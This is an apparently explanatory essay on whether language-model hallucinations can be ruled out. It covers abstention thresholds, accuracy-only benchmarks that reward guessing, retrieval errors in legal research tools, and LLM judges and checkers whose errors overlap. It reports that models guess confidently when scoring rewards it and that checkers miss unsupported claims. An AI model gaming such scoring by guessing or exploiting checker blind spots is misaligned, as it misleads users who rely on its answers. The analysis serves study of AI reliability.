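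This hierarchy, which resembles a set of floors for text generators, exists only for uncountable collections, whose members can't all be numbered. Computer programs are finite strings, so they can be numbered, and so can the languages they recognise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers any collection of such languages, so the error rate in the limit is zero.

These models also leave out most of what matters for a product. They don't limit how long the errors last. The algorithm must produce a string at every step, so it cannot abstain, but it chooses which true things to say. The compressor assistant, by contrast, has to respond to whatever the technician asks, so if it is reliable on only a narrow range of subjects, it must abstain on many questions.

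### When abstaining is better than answering

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error costs L points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × L

by answering. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If we call this threshold t, then L = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues, who credit the general approach to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, use this rule to set penalties. If an error costs as much as a correct answer earns, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

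If the model judges its chances correctly and answers only when its confidence exceeds the threshold t, at most a share 1 − t of its answers will be wrong. A threshold of 99.9%, equivalent to a penalty of 999, would limit errors to one answer in 1,000. Promising that the model will never err amounts to setting an infinite penalty, which raises the threshold to 100%, so the model should answer only when it is certain.

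For arbitrary facts, even a low threshold removes the whole statistical floor. Suppose 20% of training examples about birthdays are singletons. Then about 20% of the source's future statements will be about people whose birthdays the model has not seen. The model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing such a birthday, so abstaining is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 1/364. A model that remembers every birthday in its training data and abstains on the rest makes no errors, but it gives no answer for that 20%.

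This is consistent with the theorem. The source answers those questions and the model does not, so the model's miscalibration δ is about 20%, which lowers the bound to zero. Abstaining more often than the source is therefore a form of miscalibration. A model can be miscalibrated in this way and still assign each of its answers the correct probability of being right. Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

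### How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Errors and abstentions both score zero, so L and the threshold are zero too. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If there are finitely many possible answers and some answer is correct, at least one must have a positive chance of being right, so guessing it has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays will on average gain one point and lose nothing for the 364 errors.

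They examined ten evaluations used by popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its grader scores responses out of ten, giving 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors, so "I don't know" could easily score lower than an answer with errors.

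Their comparison of two OpenAI models on the SimpleQA questions shows what accuracy leaves out. They ran each model once with no mention of scoring and once with an instruction to make its best guess.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
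| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |

With scoring not mentioned, o4-mini has the higher accuracy but makes almost four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate and their error rates are nearly the same. GPT-5-mini's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from abstaining. (OpenAI's post about the research gives somewhat different figures from an earlier test, but the pattern is the same.)

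The table also suggests that GPT-5-mini chose fairly well when to abstain. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 points, so it would have been right on roughly one in ten of the questions it had skipped. Abstaining removed most of its errors, but more than half of the answers it still gave were wrong.

### A test with four models

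Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to make models abstain more. The model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. They ran this test on the SimpleQA questions in February 2026, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

The table gives the results before and after adding the consistency check, for questions that don't mention scoring. The paper reports accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Accuracy minus that score gives the share of questions answered wrongly, and the remaining columns follow from that share.

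| | Correct | Wrong | Answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% |

The check cut errors for every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose to fix this by stating the scoring in each question, which they call an open rubric. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. When the penalty was zero, the system did not abstain and used the second answer to choose the better of the two.

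A model that checks its answers for consistency will still return a mistake if it makes the same one twice, because the answers agree. Between 13% and 37% of the answers released after the check were still wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also used the open rubrics to test whether the models could tell when to abstain. They told the models that abstaining would earn 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer. The models abstained more as the reward rose, but at 75% and 90%, without the consistency check, all four scored lower than a system that always abstains. Scores that low mean the models were too confident in their answers. At 90%, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, but more than 10% of each model's answers were wrong. At 75%, more than a quarter were wrong.

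### Recent error and abstention rates

Newer models do better on a similar test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so always abstaining scores zero. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported at its release in November 2025 that leading models scored only slightly above zero. The best score on the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 54, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The improvement is probably real, because the company had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

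Even the model with the highest accuracy on the October version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, made many errors. Its accuracy was 68% and its net score was 46, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions and a partial answer or none to about 10%.

The test also reports an easily misread "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the October version, at 4%. On an earlier version, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small can probably answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have achieved this rate mostly by not answering.

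Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives figures that show the loss of coverage. Argon answered 51% of the questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 15%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 51%. Argon's 15% rate suggests that the figures probably come from the earlier version of the test. Multiplying each model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly, which can be used to calculate its score under different penalties.

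| | Correct | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 7% | 44 | 29 | −15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 44 | 6 | −107 |

The two models score equally if an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains. Astra is better for someone who can easily check its answers, and Argon for someone who can't. With a penalty of 9, both score worse than a system that never answers, although they might have abstained more if the questions had included that penalty. These questions are deliberately difficult, so neither model would be wrong this often in ordinary use.

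### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues hold that models can avoid hallucinations by abstaining, but press reports presented their 2025 paper as a proof that hallucinations are inevitable. Parts of their work encourage that reading. The theorem shows that errors are unavoidable for a calibrated pretrained model that has missed some arbitrary facts. The OpenAI post adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered.

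But neither statement shows that every language model must hallucinate, so the press reports were wrong about what the paper proves. The theorem does not cover a model that has learned in post-training to abstain more often than its training text does. And a model can decline to answer an unanswerable question, which lowers its accuracy but is not an error.

The authors' reply also establishes less than a buyer might think, because a model must recognise the questions on which it should abstain. The probability of an error is

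(share of questions the model would get wrong) × (probability that it answers them anyway).

Suppose the compressor assistant would get 5% of technicians' questions wrong if it answered them all. If it abstains on 99 out of 100 of the questions it would get wrong, it still gives a wrong answer to one question in 2,000, down from one in 20. To bring the rate to zero, it must abstain on every question it would get wrong.

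A generator can abstain from questions it could have answered. This reduces its coverage but causes no errors, so a safe rule for abstaining can be crude, as long as its only mistakes are unnecessary abstentions. For birthdays, a program could keep an exact list of the dates in its training data and answer only from that list.

A language model has no such list unless someone gives it one. Guo and Li showed that a model with limited memory can be as confident about some claims it has never seen as it is about the facts, so its confidence may not be an adequate substitute for the list.

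Deciding when to abstain is harder for a model with partial knowledge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can reply that it doesn't know, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough. The compressor assistant has the same problem whenever a question resembles something in its training data, such as a fault code that another manufacturer's machine uses. If the seller wants a guarantee, the decision to abstain has to depend on something more reliable than the model's confidence, such as a list of approved answers or an external check.

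## Does the floor hold when the model answers from supplied documents?

Kalai and Vempala see "no clear statistical argument" that a model given a source document, as in translation or summarising, must make claims the source doesn't support. They reason that anyone who can check an output against the source can also discard the outputs that fail. They acknowledge that models still make up facts missing from the source, even when told to use nothing else. They also note that, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 reduced these errors more than it reduced errors made without a source.

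Their reason holds only if someone can recognise bad outputs and discard them. If the compressor assistant has a floor, it must come from the difficulty of telling what the manual supports, not from facts missing from the model's training data.

### Why missing facts matter less

The proof of the singleton bound relies on the fact that no judge can do better than chance on a birthday missing from the training data. This step fails when the prompt contains the relevant page, because the model has then received the fact it needs, even if that fact is a bolt torque that appears only once on the web, or never.

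The manual does not cover every question. If a technician asks about fault code 47, which the manual does not list, the only supported response is to abstain. The model needs no information about the code to do this, because it only has to detect that the code is missing from the manual.

A model can also misread the text it is given. When DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", all the evidence was in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues call errors that contradict the prompt "intrinsic" and warn that search may not help with them. They add that when a search finds nothing useful, accuracy-only scoring still rewards the model for guessing.

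### The inequality with "valid" read as "supported"

The Is-It-Valid inequality still applies to a model with a document. With prompts, it is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ.

Let the prompt c be the technician's question together with a page of the manual. V_c is now the set of responses that the page supports, including abstentions, and E_c is the set of plausible responses that it does not support. As before, err_iiv is the model's error rate at telling the two apart. The only thing the proof assumes about validity is that the training text contains no invalid responses. Here, that means every training example that answers from a document must stick to that document. Real examples probably break this condition, because people who answer from a document often add things they already know.

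Suppose a user asks how often to change the oil, and the plausible answers are whole numbers of hours from 1 to 1,000. The page supports 500, so there are two valid responses (500 and an abstention) and 999 errors. The training source never abstains. The table shows three models.

| Model | True error rate | Floor from the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Has no page and gives all 1,000 intervals equal probability | 99.9% | 99.8% |
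| Has the page, gives 500 a probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly | 1% | None |
| Has the page, gives 500 a probability of 70% and 250 a probability of 30% | 30% | None |

The judge cannot pick out the right interval without the page, and the floor is almost as high as the true rate. In the second row, the judge has the page and makes no mistakes, so the floor drops to zero, although the model still errs in one of every hundred answers.

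The third row is more worrying. The model has confused the normal interval with the manual's 250 hours for dusty sites, yet it is a nearly perfect judge, wrongly accepting only one of the 999 errors. The inequality gives all 999 errors equal weight, and most are easy to reject, so it can fail to detect an error that the model makes often if that error is close to the right answer.

Kalai and colleagues have another theorem for questions with a few fixed choices, exactly one of them correct. It has no term for calibration:

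err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt,

where C is the smallest number of choices that any question has, and opt is the lowest error rate that any model of the given type could achieve as a judge. If 500 and 250 are the only choices, C is 2 and the error rate is at least opt. A model that can learn to tell clean sites from dusty ones has an opt of zero, so it has no floor.

A system that discards information does have a statistical floor. Suppose a technician first mentions that the site is dusty and then asks, "How often should I change the oil?", but the assistant passes only the last message to the model. If half of all such conversations concern dusty sites, a model that must name one interval will be wrong half the time, like the trigram model that receives only "out of". The assistant can avoid this floor by passing on the whole conversation, giving both intervals, or asking which kind of site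 it is.

Both theorems have limited force for commercial assistants, because post-training can make δ large and the multiple-choice theorem does not allow abstention.

### How hard it is to judge support

Exact quotation is the easiest case. If the assistant returns "Change the oil every 500 hours" as a quotation from page 62, a program can compare it with the text on that page, and the judging error is practically zero.

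When the assistant paraphrases, the judge has to compare meanings. Suppose the assistant writes, "Change the oil about every three weeks." This is right for a compressor that runs day and night, since 500 hours is just under 21 days, but a compressor that runs eight hours a day takes about nine weeks to reach 500 hours. Whether the manual supports the sentence therefore depends on how long the site runs its compressor each day.

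Checking a claim inferred from several passages also requires finding every relevant passage. Suppose one page has technicians replace the oil separator at every fourth oil change, and another sets the oil change interval at 500 hours. Together they support replacing the separator every 2,000 hours. But the chapter on dusty sites halves the oil change interval, so the separator should be replaced every 1,000 hours at those sites. A judge who has only the first two pages will approve 2,000 hours for every site.

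Negation can be harder still. No single page can support the assistant's claim "The manual requires no belt check", because any of the other 199 pages might require one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, reports a real error of this kind. Westlaw's tool stated that the court in *Reid v. Fargo* did not refer to an earlier case, *The Hesper*, when the court had expressly relied on it.

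A judge who looks for matching words can miss an omitted qualification. Suppose the manual reads, "You may use grade 32 oil if the room stays below 10 °C", and the assistant answers, "You may use grade 32 oil." Every word of the answer appears in the manual in the same order, yet the manual does not support it. In the legal study, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI answered that someone under a domestic-violence restraining order can be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region. The article it cited described a federal ban on possession but then explained that the region's appeals court had held that law unconstitutional.

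In some subjects, whether a source supports a claim depends on facts outside the text. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether an authority supports a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the stage of the case and whether the authority is still good law. An evaluator who compares only the claim and the cited passage could get all of these wrong. An equipment manual is a much easier source, though a firm that owns several versions of a machine must similarly work out which manual applies.

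This shows where a positive floor for the compressor assistant could come from, but it doesn't prove that one exists. It also shows why quotations are much easier to guarantee than free answers.

### Where a retrieval system goes wrong

The table lists the errors that can arise between the compressor assistant's search of the manual and its final answer. The evidence set is the whole manual.

| Failure | Example | Result |
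|---|---|---|
| The search misses the passage | The assistant replies, "I couldn't find an oil interval." | Incomplete, but not unsupported |
| The search misses the passage | The assistant replies, "The manual gives no oil interval." | Unsupported and false |
| The search finds the wrong passage | A technician at a clean site gets the 250-hour interval for dusty sites. | Unsupported for that site, although the figure is in the manual |
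| The model misreads the passage | The page lists 500 hours for oil and 1,000 for the air filter, and the model gives 1,000 for oil. | Unsupported |
| The model uses its memory instead | The manual's misprint gives a bolt torque of 90 newton metres, and the model answers 60 from training. | Unsupported, although true |
| The citation belongs to another claim | The assistant gives the right interval but cites the page on drive belts. | The manual supports the interval, but the cited page does not |

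Repeating the misprint would have the opposite result, a false answer that the manual supports.

Some results change if the evidence set is only the retrieved pages. Suppose the search misses the lubrication pages and the model guesses 500 hours. The manual supports that answer, but the retrieved pages don't. A seller who checks answers against the retrieved pages will count it as an error, while a technician who opens the manual will find it correct. A guarantee has to specify whether the support must come from the retrieved pages or from the whole manual.

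Magesh and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it follows the documents the model received, even if those documents were the wrong ones. Magesh and colleagues call it grounded only if it correctly cites law that governs the question. An answer that faithfully repeats an overruled case from the supplied documents is therefore grounded in the usual sense but "misgrounded" in theirs.

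Their examples show most of these failures in real products. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, LexisNexis's tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term with a similar name. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. Westlaw's tool misread a decision about the online game *Second Life* and attributed the defendant's promise to the court.

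It is harder to tell from outside when a model is relying on memory. Magesh and colleagues suggest that when a special rule conflicts with a general one, the model may have seen far more text about the general rule in training and may follow that rule instead of the retrieved passage. The compressor assistant could make the same mistake if most compressors described on the web have a different oil-change interval.

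### The study of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three tools that retrieve legal documents. Sellers had advertised some of these tools as free of hallucinations. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not select questions after seeing the answers. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and scored the responses by hand. Another scorer, who had not seen the original labels, gave the same label to 85% of a sample of 48 responses.

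They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They classed refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lacked citations for their key points. The last four rows of the table give the share of each tool's hallucinations to which each cause contributed. A hallucination can have several causes.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
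|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often overall, but only because Ask Practical Law AI gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

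The difference in causes matters for the floor because better search could remove many of the errors in Lexis+ AI but would do less for Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant documents and then reasoned badly about them. Its answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to include an error. The researchers had to identify the causes partly by guesswork, because they could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages reached the model.

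These percentages count whole responses, including those with false statements that a retrieved document may have supported, so they are not rates of unsupported claims in the sense used for the compressor manual. Magesh and colleagues also chose difficult questions, and they do not present the figures as estimates of how often lawyers encounter errors in ordinary use. They wanted to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem, and a clear set of failures was enough to answer that.

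The products have changed since the test, and LexisNexis released a second version soon after it. Errors still reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions that in October 2026 a court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The current error rate can't be estimated from one case.

### Claims and answers in a 2026 test

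A newer legal test measures something closer to support. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) studied eight systems that they could inspect, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for this design.) The 317 questions concerned the GDPR, which is the European Union's data protection law, and a national civil code. The researchers divided each answer into claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it.

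The best system combined GPT-5 with BM25, a keyword search method. On the GDPR, only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. On the civil code, the figures were 1.2% and 8.3%. The share of answers with a hallucinated claim was higher on the GDPR mostly because those answers were longer, with about 18 claims each compared with 7.5 on the civil code. The repeated-trials formula gives 24% and 9% for these numbers, close to the observed rates. The worst systems, which used a small Llama model, hallucinated at least one claim in nearly half of their answers.

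Das and colleagues also report "strict" rates for contradicted claims only. For the best system on the civil code, the strict rate is 6.1% of claims, five times the ordinary rate. Every contradicted claim is also a hallucinated one, so the strict rate could not be higher if both rates were based on the same claims and evidence. The two rates probably come from different procedures, so they cannot be used to work out how many unsupported claims were contradicted.

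The systems had particular trouble with false-premise questions in an additional set of 142 questions that the researchers used to check their results. But in the 2024 study, the commercial tools were most accurate on such questions. The 2024 study had only 22 false-premise questions and the main set of the newer study had 13, which is too few to safely conclude that systems have become worse at spotting false premises.

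### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding to test longer answers in several fields. Each of its 1,719 examples has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as answering a question or writing a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. The examples avoid mathematics and specialist knowledge, so most errors should come from reading the document or writing the answer.

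*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which has the same examples but new judges, the language models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge checks whether every claim in a response has support. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or is too vague to meet the request. The final score is the average of the two judges' results.

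Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in December 2025, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. Newer models have since replaced all five.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.8% failure rate includes answers that failed because they were unhelpful, and the judges make many errors, so it is not the share of answers that contained an unsupported claim. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, and the published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to work out the underlying counts.

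| | Judged grounded by people (252) | Judged not grounded by people (68) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted | 210 | 35 |
| GPT-5 accepted | 183 | 22 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about half of the responses that people had rejected, and GPT-5 accepted about a third. Both also rejected many responses that people had accepted. On average, the judges accepted 70% of the responses, while people accepted 79%. The score is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they make unsupported claims.

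The judges also affect comparisons over time. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of tests for language models, lists an early top score of 83.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the first version. Three older models judged that version, so the lower scores on the second do not show that models got worse.

### Inventing answers that the documents do not contain

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoided AI judges. He filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn it into documents, so he knew the right answer to every question in advance. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out. Any specific answer about something that appears nowhere in the documents is necessarily unsupported. Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, a company that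 sells AI software to businesses.

He tested 35 open-weight models. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.19% of these questions at its best settings, and the median model to about 25%. The lowest rate was 3.19% with 128,000 tokens and 10.25% with 200,000. He tested only 11 models at 200,000 tokens, and GLM 4.5 was not one of them, so part of that last increase comes from the different set of models. But most models got worse with longer input. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to about 70% at 200,000.

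A 200-page compressor manual might come to around 100,000 tokens. If the seller gives the assistant the whole manual, this removes the risk of a search missing a page, but the model may be more likely to invent claims. Retrieving only three pages keeps the input short, but the search may miss a relevant page.

Finding facts and not inventing them also proved to be separate abilities. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about a single document, yet it invented answers to 53% of the questions that the documents could not answer. Always taking the most likely token did not solve the problem, and gave the lowest rate of invention in only 47% of the combinations of model, document length and hardware that Roig compared.

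Roig calls each model's lowest measured rate "the floor", which is a different use of the word because a measured minimum is not a lower bound. The errors show that the tested systems can fail, but not that a better model, or the same model in a different system, must also err.

Some of Roig's questions provide a counterexample because they name people who appear nowhere in the documents. A program can search the documents for the name in the question and abstain if it is missing. This would reduce the rate of invention on those questions to zero for all 35 models.

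## Can a checker after the generator turn a low error rate into a guarantee?

A checker accepts or rejects a generator's claims, and the user receives only those it accepts. One simple checker is a program that searches the documents for a name before the system answers. Whether a checker can produce a guarantee depends mostly on its miss rate, the share of unsupported claims it accepts.

### What one checker does to the error rate

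Suppose the compressor assistant's language model drafts 1,000 claims, of which 50 (5%) are unsupported. A checker with a 10% miss rate accepts 5 of those 50. It also wrongly rejects 8% of the 950 supported claims, which leaves 874. Technicians therefore receive 879 claims, of which 5, or about 0.57%, are unsupported.

If u is the share of drafted claims that are unsupported, m the miss rate and r the share of supported claims that the checker rejects, then

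released error rate = u × m / (u × m + (1 − u) × (1 − r)).

The checker cuts the error rate almost ninefold but also removes 8% of the supported claims. As long as the system releases anything, the error rate is zero only if u or m is zero. Longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported claim. If errors are independent and each draft has ten claims, 40% of drafts contain at least one unsupported claim before checking and 4.9% do afterwards.

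Real checkers can do much worse than this. In the human comparison for FACTS Grounding, the GPT-5 judge accepted 32% of the responses that people had rejected and rejected 27% of those that people had accepted. A checker with these rates would only reduce 5% to 2.3%. (That judge assessed whole responses, and newer models may do better.)

A developer can also have the generator try again whenever the checker rejects a draft. This raises coverage but does not lower the error rate among accepted drafts. If 5% of the drafts for a question are unsupported, an accepted draft has a 0.57% chance of being unsupported, whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth.

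Retrying does the most harm on questions the generator usually gets wrong. Suppose 90% of the drafts for some question are unsupported. With one attempt, the system gives an unsupported answer 9% of the time and no answer 82% of the time. With unlimited attempts, it always answers eventually, and 49% of those answers are unsupported.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument about programs that models write and automatic tests check. If the tests can accept a wrong program, accuracy has an upper limit, however many times the model retries. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

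### Several checkers and their shared mistakes

A seller might add more checkers and release a claim only if all of them accept it. The table shows the results for three checkers that each miss 10% of unsupported claims and wrongly reject 8% of supported ones.

| | Released claims that are unsupported | Supported claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 0.57% | 92% |
| Three, with all mistakes independent | 0.0068% | 78% |
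| Three, with 2% of unsupported claims fooling all of them and other mistakes independent | 0.14% | 78% |
| Three that always make the same decision | 0.57% | 92% |
| Three with the same misses but independent wrong rejections | 0.67% | 78% |

Independent checkers reduce the error rate to about 1 in 15,000. Three identical checkers do no better than one. If the checkers miss the same unsupported claims but reject different supported ones, the error rate is slightly worse than with one checker, because the extra checkers remove only supported claims. If even 2% of unsupported claims get past every checker, the error rate is about twenty times the rate with independent checkers, and adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly lower it.

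Language models share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. The formula

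n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, and here it gives 1.4. Choosing between responses is a different task from checking support. But if misses on support were equally correlated, a second checker would miss about 60% of the unsupported claims that had fooled the first, instead of 10%.

Buying checkers from different companies may not help much. In this experiment, frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as the Gemini models did with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between frontier models and smaller open-weight ones. But the smaller models were less accurate, and a mixed panel of eleven did slightly worse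 by majority vote than the three frontier models alone.

Even a different type of checker can have the same blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built specifically to make decisions and finds that both make errors in the same places, so running one after the other gained little.

Some evidence suggests that different judges make largely different errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the errors were independent, because the overlap expected from independent judges depends on how often they are wrong. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges that are each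 wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%, and judges that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%.

A checker can also repeat its mistakes across several drafts. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) finds that a checker's errors on eight answers to the same question contained only as much information as 1.7 independent errors. The correlation between errors was near zero when the checker only had to ignore differences in formatting, such as a degree sign, but between 0.38 and 0.69 when it had to interpret fractions, intervals and other structured answers.

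### Why learned checkers miss some claims

A learned checker usually gives each claim a score and accepts those above a threshold. The 1,000 drafted claims might have these scores:

| Score | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 380 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 304 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 190 | 4 |
| Below 0.5 | 76 | 45 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the 10% miss rate and the 0.57% error rate among released claims. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the error rate to 0.15% but keeps only 72% of the supported claims. A threshold of 0.95 removes every unsupported claim in this sample and keeps 40% of the supported ones.

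To guarantee a miss rate of zero, the threshold must be higher than the score of any unsupported claim the generator could produce, including untested ones. The checker then rejects every supported claim that scores no higher than the highest-scoring unsupported one. If an unsupported claim can get the top score, the only safe threshold rejects everything. When the scores of supported and unsupported claims overlap, a learned checker lowers the floor, often by a lot, but it can eliminate the floor only by rejecting all the claims in the overlap.

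Overlap is common in practice. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) describe the scores that existing methods give to claims as only weakly correlated with the truth. When a model checks claims from memory, Guo and Li's memory theorem gives a reason to expect overlap even among the highest scores. A checker that has the manual avoids this problem but can still misread a page.

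Training data also limit what a checker can learn. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting hallucinations is equivalent to identifying an unknown language from examples, a task that E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 to be often impossible and that Angluin later studied. A detector that learns only from correct statements therefore typically fails unless it has further information. Reliable detection becomes possible if the detector also learns from expert-labelled errors. This is a good reason for a seller to collect such errors, but it does not establish the miss rate of any real checker.

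### Checks with a miss rate of zero

A program can decide some properties of a text exactly, which leaves no overlap. A checker for such a property has a miss rate of zero, apart from bugs. The formula then gives a released error rate of zero, whatever the generator's error rate and however many times the process is repeated. But the property a program can check is usually narrower than the one the user cares about.

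Quotation matching guarantees that the quoted words are on the cited page, but not that the page supports what they seem to mean. The quotation may leave out a condition, as with the grade 32 oil, and "open the drain valve under pressure" could match the end of a sentence that begins with "Never". Requiring whole sentences removes both problems, but a sentence can still depend on its chapter for its meaning or fail to answer the question. Matching also does not catch misprints on the page.

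With a database lookup, the model chooses a row in the manual's maintenance table and a program copies the figure from it, so the figure always matches the stored one. The model may still choose the air filter row when the question was about oil, and the table may contain an entry error. If the program also prints the row's label, as in "Air filter, replacement: 1,000 hours", a wrong choice produces an irrelevant claim that the manual supports instead of an unsupported claim about oil.

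Constrained decoding can also limit the output to fixed labels, such as "500 hours", "250 hours" and "See a supervisor". The system can still pick the wrong label, so this guarantees the form of the answer but not that it is supported. Fixed labels guarantee support only if every label is supported whatever the user asks. "Page 62 covers oil changes" meets that condition, but "500 hours" doesn't because its support depends on the question.

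Machine-checked proof has the widest reach of these methods. A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement in a formal language and a proof of it, and verifies that every step follows from fixed rules. The result is just as strong if an unreliable language model wrote the proof. Passing the check guarantees that the formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that no compressor is ever overdue for an oil change, and defines the remaining time as 500 minus the hours run, using natural numbers. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the remaining time is never negative and the proof succeeds even for a machine that has run for 540 hours.

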